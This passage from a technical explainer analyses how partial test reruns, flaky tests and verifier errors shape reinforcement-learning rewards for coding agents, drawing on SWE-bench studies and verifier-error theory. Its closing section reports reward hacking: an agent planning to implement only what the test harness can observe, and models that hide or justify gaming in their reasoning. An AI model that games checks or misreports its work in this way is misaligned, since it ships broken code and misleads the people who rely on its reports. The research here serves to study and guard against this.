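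Failures also tend to cluster, because tests in the same file often check the same part of the program. Suppose the example's suite has 100 files with 20 tests each. The trainer can run 100 tests by drawing them from the whole suite, running five whole files, or drawing one test from every file.

| What the patch breaks | 100 tests from the whole suite | Five whole files | One test from each file |
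|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tests in one file | 64% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 of the 20 tests in one file | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| One test | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Spreading the sample over the files is much better when failures cluster, and no worse when there is a single failure. It can take longer, though, because the test framework has to load 100 files instead of five. Parameterized tests that run the same code on different inputs also form natural groups to spread a sample over. In R2E-Gym, the training set that Xu and colleagues used, 43% of the tests are parameterized.

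When tests differ in running time, the trainer can also adjust the sample to include more of the fast ones. Suppose 1,800 of the example's tests take 0.1 seconds each and the other 200 take 5.1 seconds each, so the full suite still takes 20 minutes. A 5% sample with 90 fast tests and 10 slow ones takes one minute. In the same minute, the trainer could run 447 fast tests and 3 slow ones. If a single failure is equally likely to be in any test, this raises the chance of catching it from 5% to 22.5%.

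However, the chance of catching a failure in a slow test falls from 5% to 1.5%. Slow tests often exercise several components together, so they may catch more than their share of regressions. In this example, favoring fast tests is still better unless slow tests account for more than about 85% of single failures.

Estimating the number of failures from an uneven sample requires a correction. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sample includes test $i$, an unbiased estimate is

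$$\hat{f} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sampled failures}} \frac{1}{\pi_i} .$$

In the example, the sample includes about a quarter of the fast tests, so each fast test that fails counts as about 4 failures in the estimate. Each slow test that fails counts as about 67, so a single one can change the estimate a lot. A sample designed to catch failures quickly may therefore estimate their number poorly.

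A trainer can also pool the results of samples from rollouts of the same task. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group break the same test. If the trainer runs a different 100 tests on each rollout, with no overlap, it covers 800 tests and finds the regression 40% of the time. It can then run the failing test on the other seven rollouts, which takes a few seconds. If it checked each rollout separately, it would catch each one only 5% of the time.

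None of these methods uses information about what the patch changed, which can help find failing tests. Plyusnin and colleagues built a selector that found nearly all failing tests by running 15% of the suite, while a random sample of that size would find 15% of them on average. A trainer can combine the two by running every test a selector picks and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a selector picks 400 of the 2,000 tests and catches 90% of patches that break a single test. The trainer also runs 100 of the remaining 1,600 tests, which takes another minute. This catches 6.25% of the patches that the selector misses, so the overall catch rate rises from 90% to only 90.6%.

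The extra minute is more useful for measuring how often the selector fails. If 150 rollouts per step each break one test, the selector misses about 150 faulty patches over ten steps, and the random samples catch about nine of them. Dividing nine by 6.25% gives an estimate of 144 missed patches, with a standard error of about a third of that. The estimate doesn't identify the other faulty patches, but it gives a fair idea of how many the trainer accepted. If the selection method is supposed to be safe, a single repeatable failure among the remaining tests shows that one of the method's conditions doesn't hold.

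## Fixed subsets of tests and the failures they leave out

The most common partial rerun uses a fixed subset of tests, chosen once for a task and used for every attempt at it. Choosing the tests takes no time during training, and every rollout of a task is checked against the same ones. But if a patch breaks a test outside the subset, the rerun will never detect the failure, no matter how many rollouts repeat it.

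### SWE-bench's rule for choosing test files

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submitted to a project. The pull request repairs a bug and changes one or more test files, usually to add tests for the repair. The benchmark applies those test changes and the agent's patch to the original code, then runs only the test files that the pull request changed.

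Running only a task's official tests takes little time, because they make up about 1% of the full suite on average. They always include the fail-to-pass tests for the bug.

The rule is weaker as a check for regressions because it selects tests based on which test files the human developer edited, not on what the agent edited. Suppose the developer repaired a date parser and added a test to the parser's test file. An agent might fix the same bug by changing a text function that the rest of the project also uses. The benchmark would still run only the parser's test file. Test impact analysis would also select the tests for other code that uses the function, because it starts from the agent's patch.

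### Rerunning every test file on accepted patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how many failures this rule misses. They took all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every available test file in the repository against each one. They ran the same tests on the human developer's fix and looked for any that passed with that fix but failed with the agent's patch.

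To remove flaky tests, they then reran each of those tests 20 times with the human fix applied. They also ignored patches that broke only style rules, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line. The remaining failures are regressions in the software's behavior.

| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed when every test file ran | Tasks solved, official test files | Tasks solved, every test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
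| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed omitted tests, and the share of tasks solved fell by 4.5 percentage points. The agents' ranking didn't change, so the omitted tests matter less for ranking agents than for training one, where each faulty patch that is accepted earns a reward.

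One of CodeStory's patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. The task concerned session data, which a site uses to remember a visitor between pages. Django was supposed to encode this data in its older format when a setting selected an older hashing algorithm. The patch passed the tests in the official files but failed a test in a file that the pull request hadn't changed. That test covered the existing function that decodes the older format, so the new encoder was apparently incompatible with the old decoder.

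The study also allows a rough estimate of the share of failing attempts that the official files catch. Of the three agents' 1,500 attempts, 623 didn't pass the official tests. Adding the 68 accepted failures gives 691 failing attempts, so the official files caught 90% of them. Many were probably caught by the fail-to-pass tests, which reject any patch that leaves the bug in place. The official files likely catch a smaller share of patches that fix the bug but break something else.

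If an agent in training had the same rate of accepted failures per attempt, about 23 of the running example's 512 rollouts per step would be accepted failures. These three agents are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Wrong patches that pass every existing test

A full rerun catches only errors that some existing test checks for. To look for others, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which generates tests to distinguish an agent's patch from the human fix. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To remove flaky tests, it runs each candidate 20 times with each patch.

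In one task, the algebra library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch stopped the false error by skipping the check in that mode. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The human fix rejects the point, but the agent's patch accepts it.

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 accepted patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix. Running all the developers' tests flagged only 45 of those 260. But a patch can behave differently and still be right. When the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, usually because the issue didn't specify the relevant behavior.

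Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 passed every developer test. From this sample and the earlier reruns, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches are wrong. Since full reruns found failures in 7.8%, about 3% would be wrong and still pass the whole suite. The true figure could be much higher because so many patches could not be judged.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also used a language model to write extra tests, and manually reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results. They found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests. The benchmark had accepted 584 patches for those tasks, and the added tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

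In another version of the benchmark, an official test was too weak to catch a faulty patch. The task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The test removed the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch passed but raised an error when only the x value was missing. Rerunning the rest of the suite would probably not catch this error, because older tests were unlikely to cover a feature that didn't work yet.

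Yu and colleagues found another 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified by repairing the program that reads test logs. For some Django tests, the log split a test's name and result across two lines, and the program recorded a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the name. Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks. Together, the added tests and the repaired program exposed 169 wrong patches and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions.

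The causes need different remedies:

| Why the benchmark accepted a wrong patch | Number found | Would running every existing test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The failing test was in a file it didn't run | 68 of 877 accepted patches | Yes |
| No existing test caught the error | 11 of 77 patches that behaved differently from the human fix | No |
| The official tests for the task were too weak | 92 of 584 accepted patches, on 26 tasks | Only if a test elsewhere happens to cover the gap |
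| The log reader misread the results | 79 accepted patches | Not reliably, because it would misread other results too |

Only the first row measures what a partial rerun misses compared with a full one. The numbers can't be added together because they come from different groups of patches, some of which overlap.

### How developers regard the benchmark in 2026

Developers have also found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks examined, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that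 the issue didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

The second reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or solutions during training. Given a few hints, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some human fixes or task descriptions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests with low coverage, which can accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

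These criticisms make the absolute scores less meaningful, but they don't undermine the comparison between official test files and full suites. They also show that a trainer can't fix a task just by running more tests. If a required test rejects correct patches, those patches still get a reward of zero even when the trainer runs the other 99% of the suite.

### Fifteen tests for a competition problem

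Fixed subsets are also common when developers train models on programming competition problems. The model writes a short program from scratch, and each test consists of an input and the expected output. These aren't regression tests, because there is no older code to break, but the trainer faces the same choice between running all the tests and running a few.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 24,000 such problems over two and a half weeks. They kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. *Open, Compact Code Generator* reports that the trainer ran each program on the problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, and rewarded it only if it passed all 15 within a limit of 6 to 12 seconds. Even with this cap, each training iteration required more than 1,000 tests, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B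 matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*.

Long inputs are good for catching slow programs. A program that compares every pair of numbers in a list may finish quickly for 10 numbers but exceed the time limit for a million. Requiring all 15 tests to pass also prevents the model from earning partial credit by handling only the easier ones.

But the rule tends to leave out boundary cases, which often have short inputs. The averaging program used earlier to explain safe selection has to return 0 for an empty list. If a model's code doesn't handle this case, it fails only on the shortest possible input. With more than 15 tests, the longest 15 would never include that input.

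DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. A model can therefore learn a lot from a small fixed subset of tests, though the result doesn't show how much it would have learned from all of them.

Which tests are used also matters more than how many. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training on 16 test cases randomly sampled from its own generated tests with training on 16 randomly sampled from the existing public ones. The model trained on the generated tests improved for longer on medium and hard problems. The two runs also differed in their sandbox software and training problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

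### Choosing tests that expose wrong programs

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues generate new tests for competition problems and then reduce them to a smaller set, because they consider the full set too resource-intensive to use for computing rewards. The generated suites average 107 tests per problem, and the reduced ones about 20.

They first tried to choose tests by code coverage, but this didn't work well for competition problems. A likely reason is that these programs are short, so a correct and an incorrect run may execute the same lines. They reduce the suite as follows:

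1. Language models of different sizes write solutions in the style of programmers with different skill levels. Some of these solutions are wrong, and others are too slow.
2. The trainer runs the solutions and keeps tests that expose the faulty ones.
3. It adds the longest inputs, to check speed, and the shortest, to check boundary cases.
4. It fills the remaining places with tests chosen at random.

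The table compares how many synthetic wrong solutions the full and reduced suites detected, depending on which model generated the tests.

| Model that generated the tests | Full suite | Reduced suite |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.5% | 87.6% |

Across all eleven models tried, reducing the test suite lowered the share of wrong solutions detected by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. The dataset's original tests detected 89.3%, so a reduced suite from a strong model still did better than the tests it replaced. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of wrong solutions that went undetected rose from 4.4% to 5.3%. The reduced suite therefore accepted about a fifth more wrong solutions but ran only about a fifth as many tests, which is worthwhile if testing takes a large share of the time.

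The measured loss may be too low, however. Ye and colleagues produced the incorrect solutions for this evaluation the same way as the ones they had used to choose the tests. A reduced suite should do well on the kinds of mistakes used to choose it, but a model in training may make other kinds.

The reduced suites worked well in training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 15.9% on LiveCodeBench before training, 18.7% after training with the original tests and 20.1% after training with the reduced suites. No run used the full generated suites, so the experiment doesn't show whether reducing them affected learning.

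*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) supports choosing tests that catch many different mistakes. Selecting tests for diversity raised the LiveCodeBench score by about 1.5%, and less diverse tests let more faulty programs through. But even after filtering, some generated tests were invalid and rejected correct programs. In a fixed subset, an invalid test penalizes the same correct solution every time.

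### Why ten tests can be enough to choose a program

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, report that even fewer tests can be enough. They trained a small model to write tests, then used those tests to pick the candidate program that passed the most. In two experiments, going from about 10 tests to 100 improved the results little.

Ten tests that are enough to choose among candidate programs may not be enough to verify the claim "all tests pass". To choose, the tests only have to distinguish a good program from worse ones. A rare bug that every candidate shares doesn't affect that choice, but a trainer checking a claim about one program needs to find it.

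Majority voting also tolerates incorrect tests, which an all-or-nothing reward doesn't. On one benchmark, Shi and colleagues ran the model's tests on the reference code and only 85.9% passed; the rest were faulty. If the faults were independent, a correct program would pass 10 such tests only 22% of the time. The plateau may also occur because later tests from the same model mostly repeat earlier ones. If so, the plateau would reflect the limits of that model's tests more than the number of good tests a program needs.

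### Consistent rewards and permanent gaps

The best argument for a fixed subset is that a trainer can take the time to choose it carefully, because many rollouts use the same subset, as they do a dependency record. An hour of analysis spread over 80 rollouts comes to 45 seconds each. Improvements to the tests can also be reused. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task generating tests, which any later attempt at the task can use.

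A fixed subset also gives consistent rewards. Suppose two rollouts in the running example submit identical patches that break 20 of the 2,000 tests. If the trainer draws a separate random sample of 100 tests for each, each sample has a 64% chance of catching a failure, so the two patches receive different rewards 46% of the time. With a fixed subset, identical patches receive the same reward unless a test is flaky, so any other difference in advantage between rollouts reflects a difference in their code.

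But with a fixed subset, the reward can be wrong in the same way for every rollout. Suppose the subset has 100 tests, and all 80 rollouts of a task break one test outside it. The trainer accepts all 80. If it drew a separate random sample for each rollout, it would have a 5% chance of catching the failure in a given rollout and a 98% chance of catching it in at least one. Random samples would therefore occasionally penalize this mistake during training, while the fixed subset never would.

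A fixed subset of 100 tests chosen at random from 2,000 would have the same 5% average catch rate if each test were equally likely to break, but it would never catch failures in the other 1,900. A careful choice can put the tests most likely to fail in the subset, but failures in the remaining tests would still be missed.

A trainer can compromise by drawing one random sample of tests for each group of eight rollouts and a new one when the task comes up again. Identical patches in the same group then receive the same reward. If the 80 rollouts come in ten groups, the chance that at least one sample includes the broken test is 40%. The chance is 98% if the trainer draws a separate sample for each rollout, and zero if it uses a fixed subset that omits the test.

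If a test outside the fixed subset fails in an occasional full rerun, the trainer can also add it to the subset. In the example, this adds only 0.6 seconds per rollout, and every later rollout that breaks the test will fail the check. The subset still omits other tests that haven't yet failed in a full rerun, and the agent may start breaking those as training continues.

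## Random and systematic errors in a test-based reward

A partial rerun can misjudge the claim "all tests pass" in two ways. It can accept a false claim because it didn't run the failing test (an accepted failure), or reject a true claim because a flaky test failed (a false alarm). Running more tests reduces accepted failures but causes more false alarms. The effect on training depends on how often these errors happen, and even more on whether they are random or recur whenever the agent behaves in a certain way.

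### False alarms from flaky tests

Suppose each of the example's 2,000 tests fails spuriously once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance that a run of $k$ tests raises a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.9999^k .$$

A single full rerun wrongly gives a correct rollout a reward of zero about 18% of the time, compared with about 1% for a sample of 100 tests. If the 362 rollouts per step that break no regression test also fix their bugs, this error would affect about 66 of them with full reruns and about 4 with samples of 100 tests.

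GRPO can magnify these errors. When all eight rollouts of a task are correct, their advantages should all be zero. With one full rerun per rollout, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the eight fails spuriously. If exactly one does, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so training strongly discourages a correct patch.

The usual remedy is to repeat any test that fails and count only repeated failures. A full rerun has 0.2 spurious failures on average, so the repeats add about 0.12 seconds. The chance that some test fails spuriously twice in a row is about 1 in 50,000, which would cause a false alarm about once every 138 steps.

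Repeats work less well if one test causes most of the random failures. If a single test fails in a fifth of its runs and the others are reliable, the chance of a false alarm is still 4% after one repeat and takes four repeats to fall to 0.03%. Repeats don't help if a failure has a persistent cause, such as a missing network connection.

Like Facebook's retries, repeats can hide a bug that makes a test fail only some of the time. To check for one, the trainer can run the suspicious test 20 times on the baseline code and 20 times on the agent's code, which takes 24 seconds. If the test fails about ten times on the agent's code and never on the baseline, the patch almost certainly caused the failures.

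### When random errors slow learning and when they reverse it

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how random errors affect GRPO. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct rollouts that the check accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of faulty rollouts that it accepts. The analysis depends mainly on the difference between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} .$$

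$J$ is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that accepts correct and faulty rollouts equally often, and negative for one that accepts faulty rollouts more often.

For a random sample of tests, $J$ is the chance of no false alarm multiplied by the chance of catching a faulty patch. The table gives the values for the example's suite.

| Tests run | Correct patches accepted | $J$ if faulty patches break one test | $J$ if they break 20 tests |
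|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 95.1% | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 81.9% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2,000, with failing tests repeated once | 99.998% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If patches break many tests and the trainer doesn't retry failed tests, rerunning a sample of 500 tests is better than rerunning all of them, because the sample catches nearly every faulty patch and raises fewer false alarms. If the trainer retries failed tests, the full rerun is best in both cases.

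GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of faulty ones by $J/\sigma$. If $b$ is the probability that the model produces a faulty solution and $\eta$ is the learning rate, Rad and colleagues find that, in the simplest case,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, b^2 (1-b)^2 .$$

If $J$ is positive, training makes faulty solutions rarer, and random errors only slow this down. If $J$ is zero, training favors neither correct nor faulty solutions. If $J$ is negative, training makes faulty solutions more common. The model also cannot learn if $b$ is 1, because it never produces a correct solution to reinforce.

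To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests and then changed some verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
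|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive $J$ would eventually reach the same accuracy, but the experiment ended too early to confirm this. That prediction may not hold in practice, because many trainers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. With this penalty, the same analysis predicts that random errors also lower the final accuracy.

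Accepting faulty programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same $J$. The equation suggests why, predicting that for a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, learning starts at 52% of the error-free speed if the only errors are rejections of correct programs, and at 23% if the only errors are acceptances of faulty ones. The measured gains were 40% of the error-free gain with only false rejections and 23% with only false acceptances. Most errors in partial reruns are false acceptances, the more harmful kind.

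Random errors also do more harm when they change the ranking of rollouts within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns and measured the best reward on separate problems, graded without errors.

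| What they reversed together | Best validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a task's whole group of rollouts | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 |
| One test's result for one rollout | 0.854 |

Reversing a whole group's results reverses all its advantages, but if this happens to only 10% of groups, the other 90% outweigh the reversed ones. Errors in single results did the most harm, and most flaky failures are errors of this kind. The differences are uncertain, though, because some settings had only two training runs.

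### Errors that recur on the same behavior

The results so far assume one error rate for all correct rollouts and another for all faulty ones. The chance of a systematic error depends on what the agent does. Rerunning a fixed subset of tests produces such errors because every patch that fails only the omitted tests is accepted.

Even drawing a new random sample of tests for each rollout produces errors that are partly systematic. A sample is far more likely to catch a patch that breaks many tests than one that breaks few, so training discourages broad failures more than narrow ones. But every faulty patch has some chance of being caught, so correct patches still earn more reward on average.

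Dependency-based selection can make $J$ negative for a particular choice between patches. Suppose an agent can fix a bug correctly by editing a shared function, or incorrectly by adding a plugin file that the dependency record doesn't cover. The correct patch triggers a full rerun, which it fails 18% of the time because of flaky tests. The faulty patch triggers only the fail-to-pass tests, which it always passes. $J$ is then 0.82 − 1 = −0.18, and training favors the faulty patch. Repeating failed tests raises $J$ to about zero, but $J$ becomes positive only if the trainer runs a test that the faulty patch breaks.

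In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by adding them to an accurate checker. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the accurate checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
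| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

When the checker rejected a common format, the models learned to use another one and then improved as usual. Systematically accepting some wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, so the models had little left to learn from.

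The two keywords had different effects because they led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^* .$$

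Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs with trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that output $i$ would have with an accurate checker. In the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the true advantages are 1.73 for correct rollouts and −0.58 for the others. If three rollouts contain the trigger, $C$ is 0.96 when two of them are correct and −0.58 when none are.

Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative $C$ tended to make accuracy collapse, while common triggers with a positive $C$ tended to make accuracy stop improving early. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually disappeared. The checker's initial error rate predicted the results poorly. For example, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results.

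Rerunning a fixed subset that includes the fail-to-pass tests is probably more like accepting near misses than accepting any answer with a keyword, because a patch still has to pass the tests for the bug. The agent is therefore more likely to stop improving early than to collapse, although this experiment used arithmetic and planted errors.

Using an accurate checker at one step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress when accuracy had stopped improving early, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

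Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. In an experiment they describe from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. But coding agents have learned to exploit other checks, so a trainer can't count on errors staying this harmless.

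### When the share of accepted failures grows

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin analyze when training makes accepted failures more common. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that the check accepts and $q$ the share of accepted rollouts that are failures. If the check accepts every correct rollout, the share of correct rollouts is $p(1-q)$. The average reward is $p$, so it doesn't depend on $q$.

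If $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 10% to 20%, the share of correct rollouts rises from 54% to 56%. If $q$ rises to 30% instead, it falls to 49%, although the average reward is the same. In general, correctness falls when

$$p \, \frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q) \, \frac{dp}{dt} .$$

The left side is the loss from a higher share of failures among the accepted rollouts, and the right side is the gain from accepting more rollouts.

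Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters link different kinds of rollout. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct rollouts, accepted failures and rejected rollouts, respectively. Moya and colleagues prove that $q$ grows when

$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q \, \lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0 .$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct rollouts over rejected ones also favor accepted failures over correct rollouts. For example, learning to edit the right file may help the agent write a quick fix more than a complete one. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so accepted failures can reinforce their own growth.

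In the simplest case, the model chooses among three patches and can adjust the probability of each separately. One is correct, one is an accepted failure and one is rejected. The failure's share of accepted patches grows if it starts out more likely than the correct patch, even though both earn the same reward. For example, if the failure starts at 30% and the correct patch at 20%, the failure's share starts at 60% and keeps growing.

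In simulations with a simple model, correctness fell throughout training when $q$ started at 50%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and rose throughout the simulation when it started at 10%. Changing only the features of rejected responses also changed whether and when correctness fell. The earlier figure of 7.8% for accepted SWE-bench patches that failed omitted tests therefore can't be assumed safe just because it is below 10%.

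### Why the training record can't reveal accepted failures

A trainer might hope to spot accepted failures in the logs of rewards, patches and model updates. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this if it uses only these records and knows nothing else about which solutions are correct. The argument compares two situations:

1. In one, every accepted patch is correct. In the other, some accepted patches break a test that the trainer never runs.
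2. Both runs start with the same model, tasks and random choices, so the first patches are the same.
3. The check gives those patches the same rewards, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same next patches. This continues to the end of training.
4. The records are identical, so any detector gives the same answer for both. It either raises a false alarm in the first situation or misses the failures in the second.

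For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted failures without also reducing correct patches. An adjustment that discourages incorrect patches in one situation could discourage correct ones in another with the same record, and collecting more results from the same check doesn't help.

The proof doesn't rule out using other knowledge to find failures, such as a reviewer's understanding of what the code should do. It also assumes a fixed check. If the trainer keeps drawing new random samples from the whole suite, it will eventually draw any test that a patch breaks. With a fixed subset, the trainer needs a stronger check of some accepted patches, such as a full rerun.

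### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted rollouts to estimate which parameter changes make accepted failures more likely. They call this direction $\hat h$, and the direction that increases acceptance $\hat g$. At each update, the trainer moves the model away from

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g \cdot \hat h}{\lVert \hat g \rVert^2} \, \hat g .$$

Subtracting the second term removes the part of $\hat h$ that would change the acceptance rate. If acceptance keeps rising as before while accepted failures become less common, correct rollouts must become more common. When the trainer audits a random quarter of accepted rollouts, it counts each failure it finds four times to account for failures among the rollouts it didn't audit.

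They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace six digits using a given table and write the resulting 12-digit answer. The checker verified only the last two digits, much as a fixed subset covers only certain tests. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

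The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each training run then used 320 responses over 20 rounds. The table shows averages over five runs on separate test prompts.

| Training | Average number of audits | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, every accepted response audited | 292.6 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
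| Correction, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 72.0 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time, and its reward rose to nearly the maximum. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses prevented this almost as well as auditing all of them. A simpler correction that subtracts $\hat h$ directly finished slightly ahead of the more complex one, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of accepted responses audited. The more complex correction improved faster, reaching 85.0% by round 5 on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

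The mathematical guarantee assumes that the check stays the same and never rejects a correct rollout, that training follows the exact average direction of improvement, and that audits are accurate and cover every accepted failure. The correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the pull toward accepted failures. The experiment used sampled updates and partial audits, which suggests that the method can work when some of these assumptions do not hold. However, it tested only a small artificial task where the shortcut was already common. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how checking errors affect agents on longer tasks.

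Audits would also take much longer for a coding agent. With the example's 20-minute suite, 72 full reruns take 24 machine-hours and 293 take about 98. The trainer would have to repeat failed tests during these audits too. Otherwise, flaky tests would make 18% of the correct patches it audits look like accepted failures, and the correction would train the model to avoid those patches.

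## What an agent can learn about predictable checks

Training can fit an agent to the trainer's choice of tests even if the agent never finds out which tests were chosen. Suppose an agent in the running example repairs bugs in two ways. A careful fix repairs the bug only 60% of the time and never breaks a regression test. A quick fix repairs the bug 80% of the time but always breaks one regression test. If the trainer uses a fixed subset that omits this test, careful fixes earn an average reward of 0.6 and quick fixes earn 0.8.

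Training therefore makes quick fixes more common. An agent that starts by making both equally often has an average reward of 0.7, and 30% of its patches are correct. If it ends up making only quick fixes, its average reward rises to 0.8, but none of its patches are correct. With full reruns, quick fixes would earn nothing and training would discourage them. This is a simple case of the growth in accepted failures that Moya and colleagues analyze.

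### Drift and deliberate gaming

In the example, the agent drifts toward quick fixes because they earn more reward. An agent could also game the check deliberately, by reasoning about which tests the trainer will run and writing code to pass them. Either way, failing code gets accepted. If the check changes, an agent that reasons about it can adapt as soon as it learns of the change, while a habit of quick fixes lasts until further training removes it.

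An agent sometimes considers the check in its written reasoning. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a web table component and let some of them run the grading tests as they worked. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the software that runs the tests.

Reasoning that doesn't mention the check is weak evidence of drift. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models with a grader that submissions could interfere with. In one setting, they had another model read the reasoning behind confirmed cases of gaming. In their reasoning, two Qwen models hid the gaming or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and a Llama and a Gemma model did so in nearly all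 cases.

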